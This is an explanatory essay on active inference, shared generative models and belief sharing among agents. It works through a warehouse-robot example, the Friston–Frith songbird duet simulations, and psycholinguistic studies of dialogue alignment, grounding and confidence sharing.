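# Belief sharing and shared generative models as a basis for cooperation among AI agents

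## What a generative model is and what it means to share one

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action from neuroscience, developed chiefly by Karl Friston at University College London. According to the theory, an organism, or a machine built on the same lines, has a generative model, which is an internal probabilistic model of how the world produces what it senses. Perceiving, learning and acting all serve to make its sensations probable under that model. Some researchers propose to make artificial agents cooperate by having them start with a common generative model, or reach one by interacting, so that they could understand and predict one another well enough to act together. Nearly all the work behind this proposal consists of small simulations.

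Two agents can share one part of a generative model and differ in all the others.

### One robot and one corridor

Suppose a warehouse robot is in front of a corridor that is either blocked or clear. The robot cannot tell which, so the condition of the corridor is a hidden state. Its only sensor beeps 80% of the time when the corridor is blocked and 10% of the time when it is clear. Before any reading, the robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to the corridor being blocked, and then the sensor beeps.

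Bayes' theorem gives the new probability, and the sum is easiest in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it. An observation adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{blocked}\mid\text{beep})}{P(\text{clear}\mid\text{beep})}=\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}+\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1}=-1.39+2.08=0.69$$

Log-odds of 0.69 correspond to odds of two to one, or a probability of 0.67. If the corridor stays as it is, a second beep adds another 2.08 to the log-odds and raises the probability from 0.67 to 0.94, while silence subtracts 1.50 and lowers it from 0.67 to 0.31. The robot's prior belief and the sensor's evidence stay in separate terms, which matters when agents send each other numbers, because a number may contain either term or both.

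The 0.67 is the robot's posterior belief. "Belief" here means only a probability distribution over some variable. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, a mathematical synthesis of the theory, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) warn readers against the everyday sense of the word.

### The four parts

A generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden states and observations. *pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022), a Python library for building active inference agents, stores it as four arrays.

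| Part | What it holds | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| A, likelihood | Probability of each observation given each hidden state | Beep: 0.8 if blocked, 0.1 if clear |
| B, transitions | Probability of the next state given the present state and an action | Waiting changes nothing; calling a crew makes the corridor clear for certain |
| C, prior preferences | Probability the agent gives in advance to the observations it is meant to seek | Silence 0.9, beep 0.1 |
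| D, initial beliefs | Probability of each state before any observation | Blocked 0.2, clear 0.8 |

To update its belief, the agent multiplies the row of A for its observation by its prior and rescales the result. The prior is D at the first step and the previous belief multiplied by B after that. This is the whole perception step in some working models. For example, *Fleeing is believing*, a simulation of behaviour under social threat, runs it at every time step for each of its three modules.

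The lettering has stayed largely consistent, and *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) still defines its agents by the same four arrays. Readers may be confused by *Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024), which uses capital C for transitions between paths and lowercase c for preferences.

The arrays can be wrong. Heins and colleagues distinguish the generative model from the generative process, which actually produces the observations, and the two need not match. For example, our robot's sensor may be faulty while its A array describes a good one.

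Like the other three, C is a probability distribution, but it describes what the robot is supposed to bring about rather than what it takes to be the case. Da Costa and colleagues call this an optimism bias. The agent's model treats the outcomes the agent prefers as likely, and the agent then acts to make them happen. The designer usually writes C by hand, and Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, complain that hardly anyone has studied how to do it. They compared four ways of setting C for an agent crossing a small grid. Intermediate goals along the route gave the best performance, but the agent learned less about how its environment works.

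### Two kinds of free energy

For one corridor, exact Bayes takes a line. It becomes expensive in a model with many hidden variables, because the denominator of Bayes' theorem, the total probability of the observation, is a sum over every combination of states. So the agent adopts an approximate belief Q and adjusts it to lower a quantity it can compute, the variational free energy:

$$F=\mathbb{E}_Q[\ln Q(s)-\ln P(o,s)]=D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s\mid o)]-\ln P(o)$$

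$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The last term, $-\ln P(o)$, is the surprise of the observation, which is also a technical term. Since the divergence is never negative, F is an upper bound on surprise. F also equals complexity minus accuracy, where complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior and accuracy is how well the new belief accounts for the observation.

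The corridor shows the trade. A robot that ignores the beep and stays at 0.2 has a free energy of 1.89. One that leaps to 0.99 has 1.78, having paid too much in complexity. The correct 0.67 gives the minimum, 1.43, which is the surprise of an event the robot had expected 24% of the time. (In *Federated inference and belief sharing* there is a sentence to the effect that free energy is zero at the true posterior. It is the divergence that reaches zero there.)

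Expected free energy, written G, scores plans instead of beliefs. The observations have not happened yet, so the agent averages over the ones each plan would lead it to expect:

$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(o\mid C)]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk is the gap between the observations the plan predicts and the preferred ones. Ambiguity is how noisy the sensor will be in the states the plan leads to (H is entropy, a measure of spread). Agents that are also learning their A and B have a further term that rewards plans likely to improve their estimates of those arrays. One can rearrange risk and ambiguity into expected information gain and expected preference satisfaction, both with a minus sign, which explains why these agents explore without being separately instructed to.

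At a belief of 0.67, waiting scores 0.67 for risk and 0.44 for ambiguity, a total of 1.11. Calling the crew scores 0 for risk and 0.33 for ambiguity, a total of 0.33. The robot turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating −G and rescaling, so it calls the crew with probability 0.69. By waiting for another reading, it would gain about 0.24 units of information about the corridor, compared with none after a call, but that is too little to make up for the beeps it expects to hear.

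Published examples can look much more decisive than this. In Heins's *Tutorial 1*, an agent in the middle of a three-by-three grid prefers the cell on its right, and its expected free energy is 36.8 for moving left and 0.0 for moving right. The exact value for moving left is infinite, because the preference vector, C, gives every other cell a probability of zero. The code replaces zero with 10⁻¹⁶ so that the logarithm is defined, and −ln(10⁻¹⁶) is about 36.8. How strongly an agent pursues a goal depends on the probabilities somebody chooses for C.

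### Precision and the Markov blanket

Precision is the confidence attached to a signal, formally the inverse of its variance, and it sets how far the signal moves a belief. *Precision and False Perceptual Inference* gives the likelihood a precision ζ with two limits. At infinity the hidden state fully determines the observation, and at zero the observation is random whatever the state. A common way to apply ζ is to raise the entries of A to the power ζ and rescale the columns. With ζ at 1 the robot behaves as before. At 0.5 the same beep raises its belief from 0.2 to only 0.4, at 2 it raises it to 0.95, and at 0 the belief doesn't change. The sensor is the same in every case. Precision is part of the model, so it can be wrong like any other part, and an agent that receives messages from other agents needs a precision for those messages too. Preferences also have a precision, which is high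 for not being eaten and low for having coffee rather than tea in the morning.

The Markov blanket is the set of variables through which an agent and its surroundings affect each other. Da Costa and colleagues use the skin as their example. The robot's blanket consists of its sensor readings and its calls to the crew. Given these, its internal beliefs are statistically independent of the state of the corridor. If one agent's beliefs were written directly into another, the two would no longer be separate agents. Friston, Parr and colleagues therefore have their agents communicate through something the others can observe, such as a call or a word. Albarracin and Pitliya (2022) point out in *The nature of beliefs and believing* that a blanket can also surround a whole group, which then counts as one larger agent.

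The theory also claims that any system that persists and has a blanket behaves as if it were minimising free energy under some generative model. Da Costa and colleagues distinguish this principle from the hypothesis that brains compute anything like the formulas above. In its broadest form, the principle is too general to help an engineer. It applies even to rocks, so two rocks in the same field would have similar models of the weather. The proposal about AI agents has content only when the model is something definite, such as four arrays that one could compare.

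### The proposal

Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024) set out the proposal in a white paper, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*. All twenty authors list the research lab of VERSES, a company that develops active inference software, among their affiliations, so the paper presents a company's research programme as well as a scientific argument. They expect the most capable AI to come from a network of many agents, including people, rather than from one very large system. Belief sharing would hold the network together, with "certain aspects (i.e., factors)" of each agent's model serving as common ground.

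Their example is an elephant in a dark room. Someone alone in the room feels a tail, then some legs, then a trunk, and works out what the animal is. With five friends spread around the room calling out what they feel, they work it out much sooner. The group is not quite one brain with twelve hands, they say, because the friends can use each other's reports only if they already have the same notions of a trunk and a leg and the words for them. Agents will also come to share a model, or at least some factors of one, simply by interacting. The benefit is that "I can predict you and you can predict me".

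The white paper then claims that "shared goals emerge from shared narratives, which are provided by shared generative models", supporting this with a citation but no derivation. It later introduces "sympathetic intelligence", the ability of agents to share aspects of their models, take one another's perspective and understand the world similarly enough to coordinate, and treats the alignment of AI with human values as part of that subject. It also describes two ways this could go wrong. Healthy diversity in perspectives could be lost, or agents could settle into a state like that of predators and prey. The paper offers nothing specific on how to avoid the second.

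In the proposed design, a message between agents would contain the numbers that summarise a belief, a label for the factor the belief concerns, and the sender's address. The paper's roadmap lists the theory of shared intelligence as "established", but both a proof of principle and deployment at scale as "aspirational", with a timeframe of eight years.

### Four things "the same model" can mean

A second robot at the far end of the corridor could have the same model as the first in four ways, none of which implies any of the others.

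First, the robots can share the model's structure, meaning that both have a variable for this corridor with the same possible values. If the second robot came from another maker and sorted corridors into clear, half-blocked and blocked, a bare "0.67" from the first robot would have no exact translation. Friston, Parr and colleagues make this correspondence between agents' beliefs a condition of belief sharing.

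Robots with the same structure may still have different parameters, the numbers inside A and B. A robot with a better sensor, for example, ought to have a different A for that sensor. But agents that signal to each other need the same mapping from beliefs to words. In the federated inference simulations, a newcomer learns this mapping from agents that already use it.

Two robots with identical arrays will hold different current beliefs as soon as one has heard a beep and the other has not. Agents don't need to share every belief. The simulated lookouts in *Federated inference and belief sharing* tell each other where an intruder is, how near it is and whether it is friendly, but not which way each is looking.

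The last is preferences. Suppose the second robot's job is to inspect obstructions, so its C assigns 0.9 to a beep and 0.1 to silence. It can have the same A, B and D as the first robot and the same belief of 0.67. By the formula above, it then waits with probability 0.78, while the first robot calls the crew with probability 0.69.

Since C is formally part of the generative model, two agents with the same model would have the same goals, but two agents that share only "certain aspects" of one might not. Researchers do not always make clear which they mean. Albarracin and Pitliya write that the more similar agents' models are, the better they will predict each other, but do not specify which part has to be similar. Agents do not need a common C to predict each other. The first robot can predict what the inspector will do by representing the inspector's preferences, without adopting them.

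The mechanisms share different parts of a generative model. Broadcasting passes on an agent's current beliefs and requires a common structure and a common code. Learning a language from others passes on parameters. The simulated lookouts track the intruder without using preferences, because each directs its gaze only to gain information. Preferences do appear in *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, which deals with agents' expectations of what will happen next and uses C for expected results or preferences. Aligning expectations of the future could therefore affect an agent's goals, depending on which of its expectations are in C and which are in B.

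## Communication as synchrony between agents that predict each other

An agent that works beside another has to predict it, which leads to an infinite regress. If you cause much of what I sense, my model of the world must include a model of you. But you are also modelling me, so my model of you must include your model of me, which includes your model of my model of you, and so on.

Friston and Frith (2015), in *A Duet for one*, proposed a solution in which each agent uses a single model for a certain kind of signal, whoever produces it. Two people singing a duet, for example, both know the song, and each uses that knowledge to follow the tune while the other sings and to continue it when the turn changes. The listener doesn't need a separate model of the singer's mind. It works out what state it would have to be in to make that sound, and takes the singer to be in that state. So Bayesian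 brains, according to Friston and Frith, "do not predict each other – they predict themselves". If the two agents' models are the same, each can predict the other exactly, at least for a short time.

### Generalized and identical synchrony

Friston and Frith describe the result with a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Let x be the complete state of one system and y the complete state of another. The two show generalized synchrony if, once they have settled down,

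$$y=\Phi(x)$$

for some fixed function Φ, so that anyone who knew x and Φ could calculate y. Identical synchrony is the special case where Φ(x) = x and the two states are the same.

The seventeenth-century Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fell into step, because the beam passed tiny movements between them. The pendulums swung in opposite directions, so if x and y are their positions, y = Φ(x) = −x. On a graph of y against x, the points for two unconnected systems scatter widely, while those for two synchronized systems stay on a curve called the synchronization manifold. For identical synchrony, the curve is the diagonal y = x.

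Under generalized synchrony, an observer who knows Φ, the function that maps one system's state to the other's, could infer one state from the other, but neither system necessarily has Φ. Identical synchrony is more useful to the agents because each agent's state already matches its partner's, but it requires the systems to be alike. *Directed coupling in multi-brain networks underlies generalized synchrony during social exchange* states that identical synchrony emerges when the coupled systems' equations of motion have a sufficiently similar form.

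### A bird made of two attractors

Friston and Frith tried the idea on simulated songbirds, which they chose as a minimal example of communication, with no claim to model real birds. Song is continuous, so the birds' generative model consists of differential equations instead of the arrays A to D. The equations are those of the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos:

$$\dot u=\sigma(v-u),\qquad \dot v=u(\rho-w)-v,\qquad \dot w=uv-\beta w$$

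The system's behaviour depends on ρ, the Rayleigh number. With the usual values of σ and β, the three variables decay to zero if ρ is below 1. Above about 25 they are chaotic, meaning they never settle or repeat, and two copies of the system that start slightly apart soon follow unrelated paths.

Each bird has two of these systems, one on top of the other. In the fast one, two variables control the pitch (between two and five kilohertz) and loudness of a simulated vocal organ. The other runs about ten times more slowly and sets the fast one's Rayleigh number, and its drift switches the chirping on and off. The output is a series of songs, each made of distinct chirps. This design goes back to *A Hierarchy of Time-Scales and the Brain*, where a listening bird recovered the hidden states of both levels from the sound alone.

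To listen, a bird keeps a running estimate μ of the hidden states and corrects it whenever the sound differs from what it predicted. Simplified to one level, the rule is:

$$\dot\mu=f(\mu)+\kappa\,\Pi\,[\,s-g(\mu)\,]$$

f is the bird's model of how the song unfolds, g(μ) is the sound it predicts, s is the sound that reaches it, Π is the precision of its hearing, and κ is a constant. The term f keeps the estimate moving even when there is nothing to hear. Friston and Frith showed this by playing a bird a song without its last chirps. A burst of prediction error followed the silence, and the bird briefly perceived a chirp about when one was due, though at too low a pitch.

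The bird uses the same estimate to sing. It predicts the sound of the song and the proprioceptive sensations it would get from its vocal muscles. Reflexes then move the muscles until the sensations match. Active inference has no separate command to sing, so expecting to sing makes the bird sing if its reflexes are responsive enough.

### Why a singer must turn down its own voice

The reflexes' responsiveness depends on the precision of the proprioceptive errors, which Friston and Frith give as a natural logarithm. At a log-precision of −8, the reflexes do practically nothing and the bird only listens. When Friston and Frith raised this to 8 and left the log-precision of hearing at 2, the bird produced a faint, high-pitched noise with none of the structure of a song.

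The bird sang badly because it heard its own voice slightly later than it predicted. Its hearing was precise, so it treated the lag as evidence that it had the song wrong. It corrected its estimate, which changed what it sang, and it heard the changed song late as well. When Friston and Frith lowered the log-precision of hearing from 2 to 0, which reduced precision by a factor of about 7.4, the bird sang properly. They connect this with sensory attenuation, the finding that people perceive sensations they cause themselves as weaker. Hearing a delayed recording of one's own voice disrupts speech, much as the lag disrupted the bird's song. They acknowledge that a model that included the delay could also solve the problem, but attenuation is simpler.

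Movement in general requires sensory attenuation. When an agent is about to move, its sensors correctly indicate that it is still. If it gives this evidence full weight, it will conclude that it isn't moving and stay where it is.

A bird can therefore sing or listen but cannot do both at once. In the companion paper, *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* (2015), Friston and Frith give these settings for the duet:

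| | Log-precision of vocal-muscle errors | Log-precision of hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Listening | −8 (precision 0.0003) | 2 (precision 7.4) |
| Singing | 0 (precision 1) | −2 (precision 0.14) |

The log-precision of the upper level stays at 4. A bird gives sound about 55 times as much weight when listening as when singing, and a singer and a listener differ only in these two precisions. The hidden states belong to neither bird, and Friston and Frith call them "*our* expectations".

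### Out of earshot and within it

In the duet, the birds take turns, each singing for two seconds while the other listens. Both start from random expectations. When they are too far apart to hear each other, their songs diverge, as two copies of a chaotic system will. Each bird hears silence during its listening turn, and its fast states drop to zero. The slow level keeps running and restarts the song on the next turn.

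When the birds can hear each other, they synchronise almost immediately. By the end of its first listening turn, the second bird's estimates match the singer's at both levels, and it takes up the song where the other stopped. Successive passages differ, so the birds are not copying each other. Friston and Frith compare this synchrony with interactive alignment, people's tendency to converge on the same ways of speaking in a dialogue.

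The update rule above shows why it works. Once the listener's estimate equals the singer's state, the error is zero, and the two change together because both birds have the same f. If their models differ, a correct estimate becomes wrong an instant later, because the listener's f changes it differently from how the singer's state changes. Even with identical models, chaos keeps pulling the birds apart, so the listener must correct its estimate faster than the gap grows, which it can't do with a low Π. Friston and Frith acknowledge that their simulations worked only because both birds had the same generative model.

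They also acknowledge that they have not explained turn-taking. The theory accounts for why one bird has to alternate between singing and listening, but the simulation imposes the timetable that keeps the two birds in opposite phases. Later accounts try to explain the alternation without a timetable. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (Lundh, 2026), a review of the theory's textbook, quotes the textbook's explanation that a bird keeps quiet when it hears the song it predicts, because it has no error to correct, and starts to sing when it expects a song and hears none. *Generative models for sequential dynamics in active inference* (Parr, Friston and Pezzulo, 2023) gives the same explanation, but illustrates it with a figure from the 2015 work, in which the turns were preset. This rule explains why a bird starts when its partner stops, but not why the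 partner stops.

### Birds that start with different models

Agents from different makers will not start with the same model, so it matters whether they can acquire a shared one. In the companion paper, Friston and Frith gave the birds different values of θ, a parameter that sets how strongly the slow attractor influences the fast one. At θ = 0 the two levels are disconnected and the song loses its chaotic richness. One bird had θ = 1 and the other had θ = 0.5, which made the second bird's song plainer. The birds then sang to each other for 32 one-second exchanges. After each exchange, a bird's new estimate of θ became the centre of its prior for the next one, with the precision fixed at 64 (a standard deviation of one eighth).

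The two values converged, and the birds synchronized and ended up with fairly rich songs. When the birds could not hear each other, the same learning rule made their songs simpler and simpler, until they had disappeared by about the sixteenth exchange. This happened because a bird learns mainly while listening, when its hearing is precise, and the best explanation of silence is a Rayleigh number of zero. Friston and Frith conclude that the birds teach each other, since even the apparent teacher forgot how to sing without its pupil.

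This is a small result, because the birds differed in only one parameter and already shared everything else, including the slow level that organises the song. Friston and Frith needed several tries to find a parameter that the birds could learn efficiently. They write that the simulations are not a proof of concept, but in the next paragraph they say the simulations provide "proof of principle" that learning suffices for synchrony. The first description seems fairer. Others have still built on the result. *Small steps for mankind*, a later model of cumulative culture, treats generalized synchrony as having solved the problem of how people understand one another without access to each other's minds.

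Friston and Frith argue that prediction error is lowest when, and only when, the two birds' parameters are the same. This explains why the birds converge, but it is also a weakness, because it holds at any shared value. Two birds that heard each other perfectly well and both had θ = 0 would predict each other without error and sing almost nothing. Critics of the free energy principle similarly object that an agent that wanted only to avoid surprise should sit in a dark room. Lundh explains, in the theory's defence, that surprise is relative to a model, and a human's model includes a preference for light. The birds would need a comparable fixed prior that they are birds with a rich song. The learning simulation has no such prior, because each new estimate overwrites the last. Shared predictions will keep two agents synchronised, but whether they do anything useful depends on what the designer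 adds.

### Several partners, several models

If a bird with one adjustable model learns the song of a third bird, it will spoil what it learned from its first partner. In *Bayesian Filtering with Multiple Internal Models*, Isomura, Parr and Friston (2019) give the listener one model for each bird it might meet. After hearing a song, the listener fits it under every model and updates each model in proportion to the probability that the model produced the song. For example, if a song is twenty times as probable under the model of bird A as under that of bird B, and the listener considered both birds equally likely beforehand, then A's model gets about 95% of the update and B's about 5%. They tested the scheme on songs of real zebra finches, and it learned successfully with separate parameters for each model.

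This makes synchrony more plausible in a group but loses some of the original answer's simplicity, because the listener no longer has one model of "our" song. It has a separate model of each individual and has to recognise which one it is dealing with. Friston and Frith anticipated this in 2015 and wondered whether someone who has a different model for each listener is the same person in every conversation. A bird that imitated A well could also exploit recognition by song, because the listener would take it for A and update its model of A with whatever the impostor sang.

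### Whether synchrony amounts to communication

Friston and Frith go beyond their simulations when they call generalized synchrony "inevitable" between systems that try to predict each other. They reason that any system that persists and has a Markov blanket keeps returning to a limited set of joint states, and that agents that reduce their surprise make this set smaller, so the state of one constrains the state of the other. But this constraint may be very loose, just as rain in London makes some kinds of weather in Paris less likely without determining the weather there. To synchronize, the simulated birds also needed the same equations, a common channel, and hearing that was precise at the right times. In *The emergence of synchrony in networks of mutually inferring neurons*, Palacios, Isomura and colleagues (2019) treated the emergence of synchrony as a hypothesis to test on simulated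 networks in which every neuron minimises its own free energy.

The birds' song is not about anything outside itself. Its hidden states are states of the song, so neither bird can be wrong about anything beyond the duet, and Friston and Frith say plainly that they ascribe no meaning to it. Humans usually communicate about something other than the exchange itself. Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2019) extend active inference to human communication in *A World unto Itself*. They emphasise joint attention, in which two people attend to the same object and both know that they do. They propose that humans have evolved a prior belief that others are the same sort of creature as themselves, and that people communicate to gather evidence for it. That may be a reasonable prior for humans to have about each other, but an AI agent has much less reason to hold it about a system from another developer.

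Proponents responded to the missing subject by changing the model. Parr and colleagues describe a move from song to language, using a version of twenty questions as their example. One simulated agent asks another about the shapes, colours and positions of objects in a scene, choosing its questions to gain the most information, until it too can answer questions about the scene. Here a belief can be true or false, because the scene doesn't depend on what the agents think. They can communicate about it because their models include both the scene and a common vocabulary for describing it, neither of which synchrony alone supplies.

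Without such a check, two systems can synchronise on an error, because the definition y = Φ(x) relates the agents only to each other, not to the world. If two warehouse robots are both 95% sure that a clear corridor is blocked, they agree perfectly and will correctly predict each other's detours.

Agents can also synchronise when they are in conflict. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor too narrow for both, and their shared model predicts that robots of their kind never give way. Each correctly expects the other to stand still, so there is no prediction error, but neither gets through. Parr and colleagues use plants, herbivores and carnivores as an example of orderly dynamics, with each population rising and falling in response to the others. Someone who knew the equations could forecast the carnivore population from the herbivore population, but the carnivores would still eat the herbivores.

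Friston and Frith consider exchanges in which one party means to change the other. In their example, Karl explains free energy to Chris, and Chris's concept of it changes a lot while Karl's changes a little. Chris's concept changes more because his prior beliefs are less precise, so the same thing would happen if Karl were confident but wrong.

The birds also cannot lie. A bird sings by reflex, carrying out its own expectations, so its song always reveals its state. To deceive its partner, it would need another set of states for what it wanted the partner to expect. The listener couldn't guard against deception either, because it gives the same high precision to any sound that arrives during its listening turn, whatever the source. In the early simulations, it followed a song from a generator that wasn't listening to anything. Friston and Frith list deceit among the topics they leave for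 later.

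## How people in conversation come to understand each other alike

Unlike the simulated songbirds, people in conversation can tell each other when they have not understood. Psychologists have two main explanations of how people come to understand a conversation in the same way, and work on belief sharing draws on both. Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod hold that this shared understanding arises mostly automatically, because people reuse the words and ideas they have just heard. Herbert Clark holds that people work together to reach it and check that they have succeeded.

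### Alignment by priming

Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, analysed 56 dialogues between pairs playing a cooperative computer game. The players sat in separate rooms, looked at the same maze and told each other where they were. Positions in a maze have no standard names, so each pair had to find a way to describe them. Some pairs saw the maze as a collection of shapes and spoke of an "upside down T shape". Others saw a network of paths and counted along it from a corner. The two members of a pair came to use the same scheme, usually without discussing it. Garrod and Doherty (1994), in *Conversation, co-ordination and convention*, used the same game to study how whole groups settle on a shared scheme.

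*Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (Pickering and Garrod, 2004) builds its interactive alignment account on these results. Two speakers are aligned at some level, such as vocabulary or grammar, when they have the same representation at that level. The paper distinguishes this from coordination, which two lumberjacks on either end of a saw can achieve whatever each has in mind. The most important level of alignment is the situation model, a person's working picture of what the conversation is about, including who is involved, where, when and why.

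The mechanism is priming. Hearing an expression activates a mental representation, which you are then more likely to use when you speak. In one experiment, a scripted partner described a picture either as "the cowboy offering the banana to the robber" or as "the cowboy offering the robber the banana". The participant then tended to use the same construction for a different picture, and the tendency was considerably stronger if the verb was also the same. So alignment at one level strengthens alignment at another. Pickering and Garrod propose that it spreads in this way from words and grammar up to the situation model. If I adopt your phrase "two along, two up", I also start to think of the maze as a grid of paths.

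They accept that people could manage without a shared model. One player could think in shapes and translate for a partner who thinks in paths, but would then have to keep two models in mind at once. A shared model saves that effort, much as it does in Friston and Frith's duet. This argument rests on the limits of human attention, so it doesn't show that a machine must share a model with its partner.

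### Common ground

Clark's account starts from the regress that Friston and Frith also faced, which arises even when a woman mentions "the movie at the Roxy" to a friend. Clark and Catherine Marshall proposed in 1981 that people avoid it by relying on common ground, which is whatever each can reasonably assume, on the available evidence, that both know. They might both live in the same city, or have mentioned the film earlier. *Grounding* is the process of keeping common ground up to date, and *Grounding in communication* (1991) describes it as continuing from moment to moment. Grounding can fail at several levels. Clark and Krych (2004) point out that a speaker must get the listener to attend to the sound and then identify the words before the listener can work out what the speaker means and decide what to do about it.

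*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) studied grounding with tangrams, abstract figures made from seven simple shapes. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat on either side of an opaque screen, each student with the same 12 figures. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange the figures in the director's order. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the last, and their turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater".

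According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, the director presents a description and the matcher either accepts it or asks for more. They revise it until both accept it, and can then use the accepted version next time. In what they call a basic exchange, the matcher accepts the director's first attempt without any revision:

| Trial | Figures placed in a basic exchange | Figures for which the matcher asked for more |
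|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 36% |
| 2 | 55% | 12% |
| 3 | 75% | 8% |
| 4 | 80% | 3% |
| 5 | 88% | 1% |
| 6 | 84% | 3% |

Descriptions might also have shortened because fewer figures remained as the pair worked through the set. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs reply that this would shorten them equally in every trial, whereas the drop was 4.6 words per position on the first trial and only 0.4 on the last. But descriptions on the last trial averaged only eight words, so they could not have lost 4.6 words at each of eleven steps, which weakens this test. Other studies give better evidence that interaction matters. Krauss and Weinheimer found in the 1960s that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back. Schober and Clark (1989) let a third person overhear the whole conversation and arrange the same figures. These overhearers heard every word but could not ask for a better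 description, and they did worse than the matchers.

### Does it matter who the partner is?

Brennan and Clark (1996) tested the two accounts against each other more directly. Pairs sorted pictures of ordinary objects, and when there were several shoes, they settled on a specific word such as "pennyloafer". Later there was only one shoe and "shoe" would have been enough, but speakers kept saying "pennyloafer" to the same partner. *Speakers Align With Their Partner's Overspecification During Interaction* (2021) recounts that they tended to go back to the simpler word with a new partner. Brennan and Clark call such a temporary agreement about how to think of an object a conceptual pact. If priming alone explained the word choice, speakers should have used the recently repeated word with the new partner too.

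Brennan and Metzing (2004), in *Two steps forward, one step back*, objected that Pickering and Garrod ignore how flexibly people adapt to a particular partner. Shintel and Nusbaum (2004), in *Dialogue processing*, doubted that alignment could be automatic, since even basic speech perception uses mental resources. In their reply, *The interactive-alignment model*, Pickering and Garrod defended the view that modelling the other person plays a minimal role.

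Some evidence suggests that people do not always take into account what a partner knows. Speakers under time pressure describe a scene from their own point of view, even when they know that the listener sees something different, and listeners at first consider objects that they know the speaker cannot see. But Hanna and colleagues (2003) found that, from the earliest stages of comprehension, listeners looked less at an object if they knew the speaker was unaware of it. Pickering and Garrod attribute this result to a repetitive task that gave listeners explicit information about who knew what. Both sides accept that people can keep track of what a partner knows, but they disagree about how often people do it. The answer seems to depend on how much time people have and how obvious the difference in knowledge is.

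Priming faces a more serious problem outside the laboratory. *Divergence in Dialogue* (Healey, Purver and Howes, 2014) measured how often speakers in two large collections of everyday conversation reused each other's grammatical constructions, after allowing for repeated words. They did so less often than chance would predict. This is understandable, because a useful reply usually adds something new, which often needs a different construction. The finding suggests that people can understand each other well while their grammar diverges, which makes it harder to argue that shared understanding grows out of shared grammar. It doesn't show that the speakers had different situation models.

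### Exchanging confidence

*Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami et al., 2010) reports the experiment closest to belief sharing between machines. Two people each saw two brief displays and chose the one that contained a patch of slightly higher contrast. If they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. Bahrami and colleagues proposed that the partners were telling each other how confident they were.

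Suppose that a person's impression of the difference between the displays is x, with noise of standard deviation σ. Confidence is then x/σ, and sensitivity, s, is proportional to 1/σ. The pair adds the two confidences and chooses the display that the total favours. The sensitivities add up, but so do two independent sources of noise, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the total has a standard deviation of √2:

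$$s_{\text{pair}}=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The pair does better than its better member only if the weaker one's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1 times the stronger one's, or about 40% of it. If the stronger partner has a sensitivity of 1, a partner with 0.5 raises the pair to 1.06, while a partner with 0.3 lowers it to 0.92. This fitted the experiments, in which pairs with similar eyesight did better than either member, but when the experimenters added noise to one partner's display, the pair did worse than the partner with the clear one. Pairs that could not talk to each other gained nothing from being told the right answers.

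A weak partner can harm the pair's performance because confidence, x/σ, merges an impression x and its noise σ into one number, which loses information. The best way to combine two impressions is to weight each by its precision, 1/σ², but confidence weights it only by 1/σ, so the weaker partner has too much influence. If the partners could send each other x and σ separately, the pair's sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), always higher than the better member's.

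The formula also assumes that both partners report their confidence accurately. If the partner with a sensitivity of 0.5 claims twice the confidence he has, the pair's predicted sensitivity falls from 1.06 to 0.89. If two equally good partners follow the rule and one always reports the opposite of what he saw, with the same strength, the pair will do no better than chance. Nobody in the experiment had a reason to misreport, since both partners wanted the right answer.

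Confidence also has to mean the same thing to both partners. In *Coming to Terms*, Fusaroli and colleagues (2012) analysed what pairs said to each other in a task of this kind. Pairs that aligned on the words they used for confidence did much better, but aligning their language in general did not help. This is a correlation, so good pairs may just find it easier to settle on a vocabulary. Still, it fits the formula, because partners can add their confidences correctly only if "fairly sure" stands for about the same number to both of them.

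### Dialogue as active inference

Vasil and colleagues recast this research, especially that of Clark and the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, in terms of active inference. In their account, other people's mental states are hidden states, and talking is a way of finding out about them. Suppose Ann says something to express an idea. Ben guesses what she has in mind and says something to test his guess. Ann uses his reply to work out how he understood her, and they continue until both infer that they are aligned. Asking a question or pointing at an object is then a plan with a low expected free energy, because it is likely to provide information about the other person.

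This gives a reason for the shrinking tangram descriptions. Vasil and colleagues treat the choice of words as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, the two quantities that make up variational free energy. A speaker uses the shortest expression the listener is likely to understand, and the more they already share, the shorter it can be. Someone who knows the tradition needs only the name "Santa Claus", whereas someone who doesn't know it needs to be told about the red suit and the presents. The account is qualitative, as they don't fit a model to the tangram data or to any other dialogue, and the only simulation they show is the 2015 songbird duet.

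Vasil and colleagues also use precision to explain why people give up on a bad partner. In one experiment, 12-month-old infants pointed things out to an adult who neither looked back and forth between the infant and the object nor shared the infant's emotion. These infants pointed less and less over the trials, unlike infants with a responsive adult. Vasil and colleagues infer that the infants had learned to treat the adult as an imprecise source of information. But an ordinary theory of learning, in which infants stop doing what brings no response, predicts the same decline.

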